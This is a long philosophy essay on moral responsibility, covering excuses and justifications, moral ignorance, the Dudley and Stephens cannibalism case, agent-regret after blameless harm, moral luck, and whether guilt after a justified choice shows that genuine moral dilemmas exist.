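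Both pleas show that I never meant to harm your donkey. They remove blame altogether if I also took proper care. If I didn't bother to look at the animal's markings, or fired when the two donkeys were standing close together, you can blame me for that carelessness. The tenant at the cabin had checked with the letting agent, so she isn't to blame for anything.

Both pleas differ from the claim that one didn't act. In another of Sliwa's cases, a murderer drugs me unconscious, wraps my fingers around a gun and pulls the trigger. It would be odd to say I have an excuse for the killing, since I didn't kill anyone.

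A person acting under duress knows what she is doing and does it on purpose. A witness who gives false testimony because the police have frightened her, for example, knows that she is lying, but she fears what will happen if she refuses. Whether duress removes blame or only reduces it depends on how bad the threat was compared with the harm she did, and on how much courage we can ask of people.

Diminished control covers a wide range of conditions, from tiredness and provocation to compulsion. Kelly's examples include a parent under emotional strain who yells at her child. The strain makes it harder for her to keep her temper but need not take away all her control, so it normally reduces the blame without removing it. The same is true of the man who smashed the cabin window in a frenzy of grief. Something like post-hypnotic suggestion can remove blame completely, because very little of what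 the person did was up to her.

How the agent got into this condition also matters. People feel less sympathy for someone struggling with the results of her own bad choices, and Kelly explains this by asking whether she had a fair opportunity to avoid them. The pharmacist whose tea somebody drugged had no such opportunity. If she had taken the drug herself for fun before her shift, she could not offer her confusion as an excuse.

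### Not knowing that it was wrong

All these people could know that what they did is normally wrong. It is harder to say whether someone has an excuse if, like Andy the bully, he thinks his act is permissible. Botting discusses a slave-owner in ancient Greece who mistreats his slaves in *Inabilites, Excuses and Exemptions*. The slave-owner's whole culture accepts slavery, he may never have met anybody who questioned it, and he didn't choose where to be born. Defenders of what Botting calls the Inability Thesis conclude that such ignorance is at least sometimes not the agent's fault. Michele Moody-Adams rejects the thesis.

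Gideon Rosen is the best-known defender of the view that moral ignorance excuses people unless they are to blame for being ignorant. The argument proceeds by analogy with ignorance of fact:

1. Someone who does wrong because of a factual mistake is blameworthy only if she is to blame for the mistake.
2. Moral mistakes are no different in this respect.
3. So someone who does wrong because he doesn't know that it is wrong is blameworthy only if he is to blame for not knowing.
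4. The slave-owner did nothing blameworthy to bring about his ignorance.
5. So he is not blameworthy for mistreating his slaves.

If the argument is sound, a great many people who do terrible things have an excuse, because few of them ever knowingly neglected their moral education.

Elizabeth Harman denies that moral ignorance excuses, and so rejects premise 2. The tenant would have put down her stone at once if someone had told her whose cabin it was, but the slave-owner already knows that the people he beats are in pain. Harman holds that he is blameworthy because he cares too little about their pain, and that believing it doesn't matter is no defence. Her test resembles the one Björnsson would apply to Andy.

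A defender of premise 2 can reply that the slave-owner may care a great deal about doing right and would free his slaves if convinced that he ought to. But concern for doing right is worth less to his slaves than concern for them. Harman's explanation also fits the fact that the slave-owner's beliefs suit his interests.

It fits other cases less well. A woman raised in a strict sect might believe that she must never again speak to a sister who has left it. She obeys, though it breaks her heart and gains her nothing. She seems to care about her sister as much as anyone could, and she seems much less blameworthy than the slave-owner, although both are morally ignorant and both learned their mistaken beliefs at home. This suggests that moral ignorance excuses only to the extent that it doesn't come from indifference, and that the slave-owner's upbringing reduces his blame only insofar as it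 made it hard for him to develop decent concern for others.

### Why excuses excuse

According to Strawson, excuses show that the agent's attitude was acceptable all along. The man who trod on my hand, for example, wished me well. This is very plausible for accidents and mistakes, but less so for loss of temper. In one of Sliwa's examples, a co-worker's obnoxious remarks make me so angry that I pour my coffee into his lap. At that moment I want to ruin his trousers and scald his thighs. That is clearly ill will, yet I may have an excuse.

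Some philosophers hold that a wrong act is excused if it doesn't manifest a defect in the agent's character. Sliwa objects that you can't excuse betraying my secret by pointing out that you are generally discreet. On her own view, when someone does wrong, we can normally infer that she had no morally adequate intention about what to do at that moment, and an excuse is a consideration that blocks this inference. Sliwa focuses on intentions because a person can act on one desire while keeping others that conflict with it, whereas an intention about what to do now leads to action unless she revises it. A good motive is therefore not enough for an excuse. A student who cheats to avoid disappointing her parents isn't excused by her motive, even if she acts only from love and fear, because she still intends to cheat.

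A different tradition appeals to fair opportunity and holds that it is unfair to blame people who couldn't have done otherwise, or who had no reasonable chance to. This covers small children as well as people with excuses. In Brink and Nelkin's example, it might be unfair to blame a small child for failing to break up a fight between her siblings. But if fair opportunity requires that the agent was able to act well on that very occasion, the sceptic's problem returns, since we usually can't find out whether she was.

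Kelly avoids this problem by asking how much we can reasonably expect of people who face obstacles to acting well. The child who bullies others because her parents mistreat her may have been able to stop herself, and she may have acted with ill will, but behaving decently was still much harder for her than it is for most children. Kelly thinks this unfairness makes compassion fitting and blame, to that extent, misdirected. Nobody is required to feel that compassion, especially not the children she bullied.

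Kelly also argues that excuses should be kept separate from wrongness because moral principles have to guide action. If we wrote every hardship into them as an exception, they would become too cumbersome to follow. It is better to have a simple principle against bullying and make allowances when we judge the bully.

Kelly's account is the most convincing for duress, stress and provocation, but it is unconvincing about plain mistakes. The tenant faced no obstacle to having good motives, and she had them. We don't need compassion to see that she is blameless, just as we don't when someone posts a letter to the wrong address. I suspect that fairness explains more than compassion even in the harder cases, because we can pity a gambler who has ruined himself and still blame him just as much. Victor Tadros, whom Sliwa quotes, doubts that there is a general theory of excuses. Sliwa disagrees, but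 combining Strawson's explanation for mistakes with Kelly's for hardship covers the familiar cases without much difficulty.

### What turns on the difference

Neither the hiker nor the frightened witness is to blame, but the hiker had a justification and the witness had an excuse. This difference affects what other people may do. A passer-by may help the hiker break the window, and it would be wrong to stop her. The witness's brother, whom nobody has threatened, may not back up her false testimony. He may warn the defence lawyer, and probably should.

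In the tenant's case, the result of this test depends on whose information we use. On the evidence-relative reading she acts permissibly, but a neighbour who knows which cabin is hers ought to stop her and may not hand her a hammer, because her permission rests on evidence that he doesn't share. People also don't always have to stand aside for a justified act. Even if turning a trolley towards one man is permissible, it is far from obvious that he must let it hit him.

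Justifications and excuses also differ in what they allow the agent to do in future. The hiker may break in again if another blizzard catches her. The witness may not plan to lie whenever the police frighten her, though she might have an excuse again if fear led her to lie. People who plan on having an excuse tend to lose it. A father who decides in the morning to yell at his children once he gets tired can't use tiredness as an excuse that evening.

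Owing compensation is a less reliable guide to whether someone was justified or merely excused, because people in either position may have to pay. Kelly points out that in tort law, which deals with compensation for harms, someone who heroically saves a life may have to pay for property she damages on the way.

When a plea could be either a justification or an excuse, it helps to ask whether someone else could rightly have assisted. Austin observed that people who plead provocation may mean that the other person roused a passion in them, so that they were not acting wholly of their own accord, or that he had injured them so badly that they were entitled to retaliate. Suppose I poured coffee over someone who provoked me. If I was entitled to do so, a calm colleague could rightly have handed me the cup. Since the colleague plainly could not, I have an excuse at best.

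Duress can change from an excuse into a justification as the threat grows. Suppose a gunman orders a bank clerk to hand over a customer's savings. If he threatens only to insult her, she does wrong by obeying and has almost no excuse. If he threatens to kill her, she is justified. Some threats in between may not quite justify handing over the money but still excuse it, because nearly anyone would give in. The range of threats that excuse without justifying is much wider when the gunman orders her to kill a stranger, because many people think no threat to oneself could justify that, even if we understand why someone would give in.

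Partial defences can be justifications or excuses. A hiker who burns an antique chair to keep warm when there is firewood in the corner has a justification for making a fire but not for using the chair, so her act is less wrong than a vandal's. If instead she burns it because she is too cold to think clearly, we should blame her less for the same wrong.

### *R v Dudley and Stephens*

In July 1884, a storm left the crew of an English yacht, Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a man named Brooks and a seventeen-year-old boy named Richard Parker, adrift in an open boat. Hodder Education Magazines' *R v Dudley and Stephens 1884* recounts that Dudley suggested drawing lots to decide whom to sacrifice, Brooks refused to take part, and nobody consulted Parker. On the twentieth day, Dudley and Stephens killed Parker, by then weak and helpless, and all three men ate his body. A ship rescued them four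 days later.

In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, the jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten the boy, and that he would probably have died before them. It also found that there was "no greater necessity" for killing him than for killing any of the others. The jury left the judges to decide whether the killing was murder, and Coleridge delivered their unanimous judgment that it was.

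The defence argued that necessity made the killing lawful, which is a justification. Its best authority was Francis Bacon, who thought that a drowning man may push another off a plank to save himself. Coleridge preferred Matthew Hale, who held that someone in peril of death from an attacker "ought rather to die himself than kill an innocent". Hale also thought that a person who steals food out of hunger commits a felony, a view that would count against the hiker. Coleridge also asked who should judge such a necessity, and by what measure, when the person deciding stands to gain, as the sailors did when they chose to kill the weakest among them.

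One of his arguments is poor. He said that the killing would have been pointless whether a ship picked the men up the next day or never came, which ignores the possibility of a later rescue. The ship came four days later, when, on the jury's findings, the men would otherwise probably have been dead.

Another judge, Grove, argued that if the two men were justified in killing Parker, then, had no ship come, two of the three survivors would have been justified in killing the third, and the stronger of the last two in killing the weaker. Three people might then justifiably be killed to give the fourth a chance. Someone who thinks the number of lives saved justifies such killings can reject the last step, where one person dies for one, but not the step before it, where one dies for two. Grove's argument doesn't count against an excuse, because we can think each of these desperate men less to blame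 than an ordinary murderer without giving any of them permission to kill.

The plea of necessity and the conviction for murder concern the verdict on the act. Brooks could have helped with a justified killing, but because this one was not justified, he would have been right to prevent it. The men's hunger and terror bear on blame, and Coleridge took them seriously. He said that judges must often "set up standards we cannot reach ourselves", and that a man has no right to call temptation an excuse even if he might himself have yielded to it. He would not let compassion alter the definition of the crime, and he left mercy to the Crown. The court sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death, and the Crown commuted the sentence to six months' imprisonment.

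Six months is a strange punishment for murder unless one thinks the murderers were much less blameworthy than most. But the Crown may not have thought so, since one can show mercy to people who are fully to blame. Anyone who believed the killing was justified would have welcomed the commutation, but would have thought that the killers should not have been punished at all.

Kelly says that we should not hold people to a higher standard than we could confidently meet ourselves. This does not contradict Coleridge, though it sounds as if it does, because she is talking about blame and he was defining a crime. She argues that different norms apply to acts and agents, and cites in support the legal practice of settling guilt first and the sentence afterwards. She and Coleridge do conflict over the word "excuse". Coleridge used it for something that would have acquitted the men, while for Kelly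 it can also be something that leaves them guilty of murder but makes it unfair to blame them as murderers.

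## Regret, agent-regret, guilt and remorse

The tenant who broke a stranger's window on the letting agent's advice has a complete excuse. She will probably still feel worse about the window than a neighbour who only heard it break. Philosophers disagree about what this feeling is and whether it makes sense for a blameless person to have it.

### Four backward-looking feelings

To tell such feelings apart, we can ask what each is about, what belief it presupposes and what it moves the person to do.

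Regret is the broadest of the four emotions. Bernard Williams, in his essay "Moral Luck" (1976), took its central thought to be "how much better if it had been otherwise". We can feel it even when nobody has done anything. Sussman, in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, says that one might regret that the summer has been so hot, or even that the circle cannot be squared. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* sets a narrower limit, because it sounds strained to say one regrets the Black Death when one has no stake in it. Daniel Jacobson thinks that regret always concerns one's own errors. Ferguson (2024), in *Feeling Responsible*, says that Jacobson would say onlookers feel dismay instead. This dispute seems to be largely about how to use the word "regret".

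In agent-regret, a person regrets something bad as their own doing. The feeling presupposes only that they caused it, and it moves them to make amends in person. Sussman stresses that a payment from a common insurance fund wouldn't satisfy the feeling, just as an official statement from his head of department wouldn't satisfy his need to apologise to a student he had insulted.

On the usual view, remorse and guilt both presuppose that one has done wrong. Sussman thinks remorse is more about the wrongful act, while guilt is more about oneself and what one deserves for it. This would explain why we criticise people for wallowing in their guilt but not in their remorse. He also thinks that feeling remorse means accepting an obligation to apologise or make amends, not just believing that one has it. A bystander can believe that the wrongdoer ought to apologise, but she can't feel remorse on his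 behalf, because she can't take on his obligation.

| Feeling | What it is about | What it presupposes | What it moves the person to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Anything that could have gone better | That some alternative was better | Wish it undone; choose differently next time, if the choice was hers |
| Agent-regret | Something bad, as her own doing | That she caused it | Make amends in person |
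| Remorse | A wrong she did, and often its victim | That she is to blame | Apologise, make restitution, reform |
| Guilt | Herself, as the one who did it | That she did wrong (disputed) | Make amends, accept reproach or punishment |

Shame is related to these emotions, but it is about a defect in oneself or how one looks to other people, and it makes one want to hide.

In *Cousins of Regret*, Morton doubts that the boundaries between these feelings are very deep. People can have one of them without believing what it presupposes, much as they can be terrified of a spider they know to be harmless. He discusses a woman who still feels remorse for a murder although she knows she was nowhere near it. Morton would rather classify the feelings by the point of view the person imagines. Someone who feels guilt imagines an authority condemning them, and someone who feels remorse imagines the act being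 judged by what it did to the victim. Someone who feels regret imagines a well-informed judge who would have preferred a different act. We can describe any number of other feelings, most of which have no name, by varying the imagined judge.

One of Ferguson's examples supports him. Martha, a schoolgirl, learns that her grandfather helped build the atomic bomb. She feels more than a spectator would, but she can't feel agent-regret, because she had no part in it. Ferguson has to invent the term "social-regret" for her feeling.

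If Morton is right, we shouldn't put much trust in the names people give their own feelings. But we can still ask what would have to be true for any feeling to be fitting. The woman's remorse for the murder is painful and real, but it isn't fitting, because she didn't commit it.

### The lorry driver

Williams imagines a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. Anyone who saw it would be horrified, but the driver will feel something they don't, because he killed the child. People will try to console him by pointing out that he couldn't have stopped, and they will be right to try. But Williams thinks we would have some doubts about a driver who "too blandly or readily" came to feel only what a spectator feels.

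Real drivers describe something similar. Darin Strauss was eighteen when his car hit and killed a classmate who had swerved her bicycle across two lanes of traffic in front of him. Zhao reports in *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* that the police cleared him, and that he felt guilty for decades without ever blaming himself for her death. Another driver, briefly blinded by a gleam of light, hit and killed a motorcyclist. She grew impatient with friends who kept telling her that it wasn't her fault. She agreed that it was an accident, but she had still taken the man's life, and she couldn't see why nobody understood this.

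These cases are puzzling because each of the following claims is plausible, but they can't all be true:

1. It is fitting to reproach oneself for a harm, and to feel that one must make amends for it, only if one was at fault.
2. The lorry driver was not at fault.
3. It is fitting for the lorry driver to reproach himself and to feel that he must make amends.

MacKenzie's *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* uses a less terrible case to show how odd our reactions are. In 2006, a visitor to the Fitzwilliam Museum in Cambridge tripped on his shoelace, fell downstairs and shattered some Qing vases. If he reproached himself, we would tell him not to, yet we would think less of him if he didn't reproach himself at all.

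Saying that the driver did something wrong doesn't solve the puzzle, because the second claim is about fault. Sliwa thinks he did act wrongly, because our obligation is not to kill people, rather than merely not to kill them carelessly. This is quite natural if we judge wrongness by the facts, and it puts the driver in the same position as the tenant. But Sliwa agrees that he was neither reckless nor negligent.

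### Explanations of agent-regret

Some philosophers would give up the third claim. They could say that the driver's feeling is irrational but that only a decent person would have it. Sussman makes a good case for this answer before rejecting it. The driver can't be sure that he was paying enough attention, and he knows that people judge themselves leniently. Failing to apologise if he is at fault would be much worse than apologising needlessly. The parents may also want somebody to blame for a while, and it would be cruel to argue with them. So a driver who sees at once that he is blameless, and feels accordingly, is more likely to be complacent than unusually rational. This also explains why his feeling ought to fade once people with less at stake have cleared him.

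But agent-regret can be fitting even when I have no reason to doubt my conduct. In MacKenzie's example, I serve you clam chowder, and you have a shellfish allergy that neither of us knew about. You spend a week in hospital. I have no reason to search my conscience, but it would be odd if I felt no worse about it than anyone else does. Explaining agent-regret as self-doubt would also make it too common. Other visitors to the museum could have warned the man about his shoelace and might well wonder why they didn't, but we don't expect them to feel as he does about the vases.

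Zhao rejects the first claim instead. He argues that agent-regret is a kind of guilt, because it hurts and moves people to make amends in the same way, and because people like Strauss call it "guilt". On his account, guilt represents some part of the self as implicated in something bad. Most of us identify with our will, so we feel guilty when we choose badly. We also identify with our agency, which includes everything we do, even by accident, and this is why the lorry driver feels guilty. Some people identify even with their mere causal presence in the world. Elvis Presley, whose twin was stillborn, apparently felt guilty because he thought he had taken more than his share of nutrients in the womb. A man whose car overturned on an icy bridge felt guilty after a firefighter coming to rescue him fell to his death. Neither man had done anything to cause the death in the way the driver had,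 so "agent-regret" is a poor name for what they felt.

Zhao's account describes well how guilt spreads, but it doesn't establish that the driver's guilt is fitting. Zhao says that whether it is fitting depends on what really belongs to the self, which his account leaves open. If a person is only his will, as the Stoics thought, the driver's guilt is a mistake.

Guilt and agent-regret are also less alike than Zhao suggests. A guilty driver should resolve to drive differently and accept punishment. Sussman observes that a faultless driver's apology need not express any change of heart, because he has nothing to change. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* likewise denies that a faultless driver should feel guilty, and suggests that he will think something like "if only I hadn't been on the road at just that moment".

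Zhao considers the reply that blameless people who feel guilty are under a kind of illusion. They know they aren't at fault but can't help seeing themselves as if they were, just as his mother is afraid of snakes on television. He answers that such illusions come from usually reliable assumptions, and that "if I caused it, I am to blame" is false far too often to be one of them. But he also grants that we flinch at garden hoses, because mistaking a hose for a snake is much less harmful than mistaking a snake for a hose. Overlooking one's own faults can also do harm, since other people resent it. An assumption that makes us feel guilty too often might therefore persist for the same reason as the one that makes us flinch.

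Julie Tannenbaum accepts the first claim as it applies to obligations but adds a second standard. The driver has broken no obligation, yet he values not harming people, and his action has failed to live up to that value. He can judge it a failure much as a tennis player can judge her match a failure when the wind has ruined her serve. MacKenzie replies that nobody has to feel bad about losing a match because of the wind, and we may even admire a player who shrugs it off. But we wouldn't admire the driver for shrugging off the death of a child. Tannenbaum's account also seems to give him the wrong reason for approaching the parents. They would hope he came because he had killed their child, not because he wanted to reaffirm his values.

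MacKenzie's own answer compares agent-regret with embarrassment. Suppose an airline loses John's suitcase and he has to attend a formal wedding in jeans and a ripped T-shirt. It isn't his fault, but he is embarrassed and apologises, and the couple tell him there is no need. Anyone who knows the rules of etiquette understands this. We can ask whether etiquette as a whole does any good, or whether its rules call for embarrassment at this wedding, but it makes no sense to ask whether embarrassment is rational apart from any such rules. MacKenzie thinks that agent-regret likewise belongs to a social practice that helps people cope with bad luck. In this practice, the driver plays the "bad guy", so that the parents have someone to be angry with and perhaps, in time, to forgive. By accepting the role, the driver can comfort them and regain his standing with other people.

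An obvious worry is that the practice requires people to be confused, since it is unclear how the mother can be angry with the driver if she knows that he is blameless. MacKenzie replies that practices can give things a new significance, just as they turn a piece of paper into a five-dollar bill. But people can spend a banknote while knowing that it is only paper, whereas anger at a person normally involves the thought that he has behaved badly, and a practice can't make that thought true. Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, argues that we should look for ways of responding to faultless harms that don't blame the agent. A practice with no bad guy would be fairer to the driver, and people could still ask him to go and see the parents.

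Sussman offers a stranger explanation. As the lorry bears down on the child, the driver is an innocent threat to her. If she had a rocket launcher, she might be entitled to fire it at him to save her life, and he might be entitled to shoot back. Another motorist might be entitled to ram the lorry. Bad luck has made enemies of people who have done nothing wrong. Afterwards they all know the danger is over, but they still need to acknowledge together that they are no longer enemies. We have no ceremony for this, so we use apology and forgiveness instead.

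The driver should therefore ask to be forgiven, and the parents should tell him that there is nothing to forgive. Sussman compares this to offering to pay for dinner when he eats out with his much richer father. He expects his father to refuse, but he would pay if his father accepted. Sussman's account also explains why agent-regret has no happy counterpart. If I stop a child to ask her a question and unknowingly keep her out of the path of a lorry, I will be glad, but I was never her enemy, so we have no peace to make.

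However, Sussman's explanation doesn't fit the man on the icy bridge. He was no threat to the firefighter, who would never have been entitled to use force against him, but he seems to have felt much as the lorry driver does. Sussman could reply that this is a different feeling, or that it is irrational. His account also explains the apology better than the pain. If the child had been an orphan whom nobody knew, the driver would have nobody to make peace with, but we would still expect him to lie awake.

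Much of the puzzle comes from treating the driver's reaction as a single thing. One part is pain at the thought that he has killed a child. That thought is true, and Williams was right that people understand their lives partly through what they have done, including what they didn't mean to do. This makes the pain fitting, whether or not he was at fault. If he also blames himself, he is making a mistake, and his friends should tell him so.

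The driver also feels that he must make amends. MacKenzie reports that R. Jay Wallace thinks it implausible that a blameless person would be right to feel this. MacKenzie and Sussman at least explain why the driver should go to the parents. Whether he owes them anything depends on what people can owe for permissible acts.

### Luck in how things turn out

Thomas Nagel replied to Williams in 1976 with an essay of the same title about people who are at fault. *Can it ever be a matter of luck whether what you do is right or wrong?* gives the standard example, in which one negligent driver hits a child and another, equally negligent, misses. For instance, both drivers might have neglected to have their brakes checked, and the brakes might fail in both cars on the same morning, with a child in the road ahead of only one of them.

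Most people would blame the driver who killed the child more than the one who didn't, though experiments are needed to show how far judgments of blame follow outcomes. But neither driver had any control over where the child was. Nagel, whose essay appears in *Responsibility and Moral Luck*, found it intuitively plausible that we can't morally assess people for what is due to factors they can't control. Yet we do so all the time, and he called this "moral luck". He thought the problem had no satisfactory solution.

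A natural response is that luck affects what the two drivers owe and what they should feel, but not how much they are to blame. MacKenzie holds something like this about faultless drivers, since the practice of moral luck can require them to apologize without making them blameworthy. The response is plausible for careless drivers too. If the brakes fail in thick fog, the two drivers, like Alfred and Albert with their identical bottles, differ only in something that neither knows about or controls. The driver who hits the child has more to answer for, because she is to blame for a death as well as for neglecting her brakes, but it doesn't follow that she is more to blame.

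If the two drivers are equally to blame, as this response holds, we are either too hard on the one who kills or far too easy on the many people who put off having their brakes checked. The response is also hard to limit. Suppose a third driver, just as careless, would have neglected his brakes too, but his car happened to be stolen the week before. If luck can never affect blame, he should be as blameworthy as the other two, although he neglected nothing. A defender can say that only luck after the act is irrelevant, but she then has to explain why the theft matters when the position of the child does not.

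There is a further difficulty for anyone who, like Mason, ties blameworthiness to fitting guilt. If the driver who kills should feel guiltier than the other driver, she would seem to be more blameworthy after all. The best reply is that both drivers should feel the same remorse for neglecting their brakes, and that the driver who killed should also feel agent-regret. We already know that agent-regret can occur without blame, because the faultless lorry driver feels it. The two feelings will hardly seem separate to her, but they have different grounds. (Zhao can't make quite the same reply, since he thinks that agent-regret is guilt. He would have to say that only guilt about one's will is a sign of blame.)

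Adding a careful driver who has an ordinary journey gives four cases. The verdicts here are evidence-relative.

| Driver | Verdict on the driving | Blame | Fitting feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, nothing happens | Permissible | None | None in particular |
| Careful, a child dies | Permissible | None | Agent-regret |
| Careless, nothing happens | Impermissible | Some | Remorse |
| Careless, a child dies | Impermissible | The same (disputed) | Remorse and agent-regret |

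The two careful drivers' acts get the same verdict, and neither driver is to blame. Yet one of them should be devastated, while the other can go home and forget about the drive. So we can't infer what an agent should feel from the verdict on her act, even if we also know how much she is to blame.

Someone who judges acts by the facts could object that, as Sliwa thinks, the careful driver who kills a child has done something wrong, so the verdicts differ. But then we can compare him with the tenant, who matches him on both verdicts and on blame. She should be sorry about the window and write to its owner, but we would be appalled if the driver felt no worse about the child than she does about the window.

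## Moral residue after a justified choice

Unlike the lorry driver and the tenant, who never meant to harm anyone, some people do harm on purpose because every alternative is worse. "Moral residue" is what such a person still owes, or fittingly feels, after choosing correctly. Some philosophers think it proves that people occasionally face situations in which they can't avoid doing wrong.

### Resolvable conflicts and genuine dilemmas

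In a resolvable conflict of duties, one duty outweighs the other. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you find someone badly hurt in an accident. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, treats this as a standard example. All things considered, you ought to help the victim and miss lunch. But you still owe your friend, who has been waiting alone at the restaurant, at least an explanation.

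In a genuine dilemma, the agent does wrong whatever she does. The most famous candidate comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a Nazi forces Sophie to choose which of her two children will die. If she refuses, he will have both killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* notes that she seems to have an equally strong reason to save each child. She gives one up, and the choice does her lasting damage.

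Some dispute that Sophie's dilemma is genuine. Zimmerman could call it a tie, in which Sophie had to save one of her children but would have done nothing wrong by saving either.

Not knowing which act is right doesn't make a choice a moral dilemma, because a right act may still be available. McConnell also sets aside conflicts that people create themselves, for example by making two promises that they know they can't both keep. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, excludes choices among equally needy people if none of them has a particular claim on the agent's help, because failing to benefit someone isn't always wrong. Greenspan (1983) describes an example of Ruth Barcan Marcus's in which a doctor can save only one of two patients who need him equally. Each arguably has a claim on him as his patient. Under Sayre-McCord's exclusion, a passer-by with one lifebelt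 and two drowning strangers would not be in a dilemma.

### The argument from residue

Bernard Williams's "Ethical Consistency" (1965) and Marcus's "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980) both defend the existence of genuine dilemmas. Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, sets out the argument from residue in four steps, which come to roughly this:

1. Someone seems to be obliged to do each of two things, and she can't do both.
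2. Whichever she does, guilt will be fitting afterwards.
3. Guilt is fitting only if she has done wrong.
4. So whichever she does, she does wrong, and the dilemma is genuine.

Williams often wrote of regret rather than guilt. But the argument works only if it is about guilt or something close to it, because premise 3 is plainly false when applied to regret.

Williams's main example is Agamemnon, in Aeschylus's play. The goddess Artemis has sent bad weather to keep the Greek fleet from sailing to Troy, and a prophet says it will sail only if Agamemnon, its commander, sacrifices his daughter Iphigeneia. He kills her. If he had refused, he would have failed the expedition. Williams thinks Agamemnon has reason for regret either way, and that philosophers who deny this "eliminate from the scene" the duty he didn't act on.

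Williams supported this by comparing conflicts of duty with conflicts of belief. If I believe that a shop shuts at five but remember reading that it shuts at six, I become less sure of at least one of the two. When I find out which is true, I drop the other without a sense of loss. But Agamemnon doesn't become less sure that he ought to spare his daughter when he learns that the fleet can't sail unless he sacrifices her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, Williams held that rationality requires us to think that conflicts of belief can ultimately be eliminated, but doesn't require us to think the same of ethical conflicts.

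Believing in dilemmas has a cost in logic. McConnell shows that the following claims can't all be true, where O(A) again means that A is required:

- There are dilemmas. In some cases O(A) and O(B), but nobody could do both A and B.
- "Ought" implies "can". If O(A), then the agent can do A.
- Duties agglomerate. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B).

In a moral dilemma, an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both. If duties agglomerate, she ought to do both A and B. If "ought" also implies "can", she can do both, which is a contradiction.

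Williams gave up the principle that duties agglomerate. Agamemnon could have spared his daughter or saved the expedition, but not both, so he could have fulfilled each duty taken separately. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, thinks this remedy is too crude. If I ought to feed the cat and I ought to water the plants, it surely follows that I ought to do both. He would keep agglomeration but make it conditional on "ought" implying "can", so that conflicting duties don't add up to an impossible one.

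Marcus argued that moral dilemmas don't make morality inconsistent. According to an abstract of her paper on PhilArchive, she counts moral principles as consistent if people can obey all of them in some possible world. A doctor's duty to save every patient in need passes this test, because he can fulfill it when few patients need him.

Someone who believes in dilemmas must also give up either the principle that whatever is required is permissible or the principle that nothing permissible is forbidden. Both principles are hard to give up. But Sayre-McCord, who rejects dilemmas, admits that his side can't settle the matter by insisting on principles the other side denies. So the dispute depends largely on whether guilt is fitting whichever option the agent takes.

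### Guilt or regret?

McConnell attacks premise 2. He thinks the fitting response to a hard choice is regret, which is appropriate whenever something good is lost or something bad happens, even unavoidably. Remorse presupposes wrongdoing, so anyone who assumes that Agamemnon would have had to feel remorse either way has already assumed that both options were wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

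McConnell is right that the argument can't start from remorse, but his alternative is too general. He says that someone who has done the most rational thing can't regret having done it, and can only regret having to live in a world where such choices arise. Anyone can regret that, including the other people in the restaurant, but unlike them, you have a reason to ring your friend. McConnell would do better to say that you should feel agent-regret.

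Williams could reply that agent-regret isn't enough when the harm is deliberate. Unlike the lorry driver, Agamemnon can't tell himself that he never chose for the child to die. This probably makes his memories harder to live with, but choosing a harm doesn't by itself make an act wrong. A surgeon who takes off a leg to save a patient's life also chooses the harm, and nobody thinks she has done wrong.

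McConnell also argues from the fact that people in these situations ask for advice. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who asked what to do because he wanted to join the Free French forces but his mother depended on him. McConnell says that an adviser who believed the dilemma was genuine could tell the student only that he ought both to join and to stay with her, which would not help him. People also worry afterwards about whether they chose correctly, but if both options were wrong, they already know that they did not.

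Someone who believes in dilemmas can say that the student needs advice to find out whether his dilemma is genuine. McConnell replies that if we must treat every conflict as though it had a solution, we have no grounds for thinking that any conflict lacks one. This reply goes too far, because Sophie had no use for advice and nobody supposes that further thought would have shown her which child to save. Her case shows that some conflicts have no single right answer, but this may mean only that two options can tie.

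How many people feel guilty after a justified choice is a question for psychologists. The philosophers in this debate mostly rely on tragedies, novels and their own lives, which are not a representative sample. A good study would question people who had made opposite choices in the same conflict, and ask separately whether they felt guilty, wished things had gone otherwise or wanted to make amends. But even if all of them felt guilty, premise 2 would not follow, because people can feel guilt that isn't fitting.

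### Guilt that is natural but not accurate

Others who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist grant that decent people will feel guilty whatever they choose, and that this guilt is good. Cholbi reports Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's suggestion that self-reproach moves people to compensate those they have hurt and to change the institutions that put people in such situations. A doctor who feels guilty about the choices she made in treating dying patients may start campaigning for better palliative care.

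Cholbi objects that this is the wrong kind of explanation. It shows that the doctor's guilt has good effects, whereas according to the argument from residue, her guilt is a correct response to what she did. But an opponent of dilemmas can accept this objection. He only needs to explain our approval of guilt in a way that doesn't require the guilt to be accurate, and he can do so by citing its good effects.

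The same point weakens some of the evidence for premise 2. Sayre-McCord observes that the more easily Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter, the more vicious we think him. That is true, but it is evidence of what a loving father would feel, which may differ from what the facts warrant. We would also think less of a mother who felt no fear while surgeons operated on her son, even if the operation were safe.

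Premise 3 is also open to doubt. In *Practical guilt*, Greenspan defends a "non-judgmentalist" account of emotions, on which guilt can be appropriate even for some unavoidable wrongdoing. Greenspan herself takes dilemmas seriously, but if someone can appropriately feel guilty without judging herself to be at fault, guilt is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the argument requires.

The best answer is that guilt would then depend on an illusion. If Sophie believed that her guilt was useful but inaccurate, she would have a reason to get rid of it, and it seems wrong to hope that she forgets so easily. Yet her friends would surely tell her that she did nothing wrong, hoping that she stops feeling guilty, though not that she stops grieving.

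### An ideal of deliberation and a complaint of unfairness

Cholbi accepts that self-reproach is rational whichever option the agent takes, but he explains it without taking a side on whether dilemmas exist. He borrows Kant's notion of a regulative ideal, an assumption that an inquiry has to proceed on even though it can't be proved. Kant thought that scientists have to assume in this way that all knowledge forms a single system. Cholbi thinks the denial of dilemmas is a regulative ideal for moral deliberation, because anyone who seriously asks what she ought to do has to assume there is an answer.

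An apparent dilemma threatens that hope. According to Cholbi, someone who cares about morality then feels that she has failed both morality and herself, because finding an answer was her own aim. This is why she reproaches herself. Onlookers may think that she chose badly, but they sympathise with her because the problem was hers to solve.

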